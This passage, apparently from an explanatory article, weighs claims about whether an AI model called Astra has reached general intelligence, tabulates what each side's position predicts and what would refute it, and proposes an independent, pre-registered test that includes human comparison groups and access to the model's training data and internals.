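Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A machine can have human-level intelligence without exceeding Goertzel's abilities, so his first point is an objection to calling Astra superintelligent. The lack of a creative spark is more relevant to general intelligence, but he would have to say what work would demonstrate one.

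Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made the most testable remark. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He would probably be proved right, because critics can search through any number of tasks for one that Astra fails. A fairer test would use a hundred everyday tasks for eight-year-olds, chosen before anyone had tried them on the model.

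*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, applied a definition from August 2025 that requires learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It concluded that Astra had reached the lowest of four stages. Astra had written its own programs while playing unfamiliar games, but it lost what it had learned at the end of the session, and collaboration was its weakest point. Forrester deserves credit for setting its criteria beforehand, but the lowest stage requires effective work only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which sounds more like a good narrow system than a general one.

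Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had co-written the ten-ability definition and then answered Huang with the ten tasks. But Marcus and Brundage had agreed on those tasks before the definition appeared, so Marcus hadn't invented a new standard in response to Astra. The complaint that several of the tasks are superhuman by ordinary standards is fair.

### What each position predicts

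A position is open to evidence only if its supporters can name a result that would count against it.

| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence is already here (Chen and colleagues) | Models will do expert work in new subjects, with failures comparable to people's | Under fair conditions, models often fail new tasks that most people can do |
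| Test scores overstate ability (Marcus and co-authors) | Performance will drop when conditions differ modestly from the tests | Models work reliably on new, open-ended problems without help |
| A particular ability is missing (Hendrycks and colleagues: lasting memory; Conner: forming goals) | Failures will cluster in work that needs that ability | Models gain the ability, or do the work just as well without it |
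| General intelligence is not one thing (Gopnik) | Abilities will improve unevenly, and some will conflict | One identifiable process turns out to control nearly all abilities, in people as well as machines |
| The known mechanism is a sufficient explanation (Vannacci) | None, if "mechanism" covers everything the computer does | **No result could**, on that reading |
| Computers can only simulate intelligence (Feser; Searle) | None about how well a machine will perform | **No result could** |
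| AGI has arrived, with no definition given (Huang) | None | **No result could**, until he says what he means |

A philosophical position can be true even if no experiment can refute it. People have to judge such a position by its premises, as with the Chinese room argument, and a model's mistakes are not evidence for it. People who believe that machines have general intelligence can also hold a view that no result could count for or against. If AGI arrived when machines began to use language, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues, later successes and failures are irrelevant to whether it has arrived.

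### A decisive test

To settle their disagreement by experiment, Chen and Marcus could have independent examiners write new tasks after the developer had fixed the model's weights, and keep them private. The examiners would draw the tasks at random from a wide range agreed beforehand, including some whose answers can't be checked automatically. If a system could do only 95% of the tasks in the range, its chance of succeeding on 59 random ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Succeeding on all 59 would therefore be good evidence that it could do more than 95% of them, which is a reasonable reading of "almost all". The conclusion would hold only for that range, though, and nobody has a list of all the cognitive tasks that people do.

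Both sides would also agree on the pass mark and on what each would conclude from a pass or a failure. They would have to specify the software around the model, the number of attempts and the amount of human help, because each can change a score, as the memory software did for Astra on the ARC games. Some tasks should last for months and include feedback, since a test that takes an afternoon can't show whether a system learns from experience in a job.

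People would take the same test, with the same instructions, tools and chances to practise. The examiners should report individual scores, because a panel of specialists would beat almost any single person. Children could attempt the simpler tasks, which would test Walsh's prediction fairly.

Finally, the examiners would need access to the model's training data and internal workings. They could search the data for close copies of the tasks. They could also edit the model's internal record of a plan, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's record of the board, and see whether its actions changed to match. *Agentic Large Language Models* considers evidence from such interventions the strongest but finds it mostly absent for agents. Outside researchers can't collect it on a system like Astra unless OpenAI lets them examine the system.
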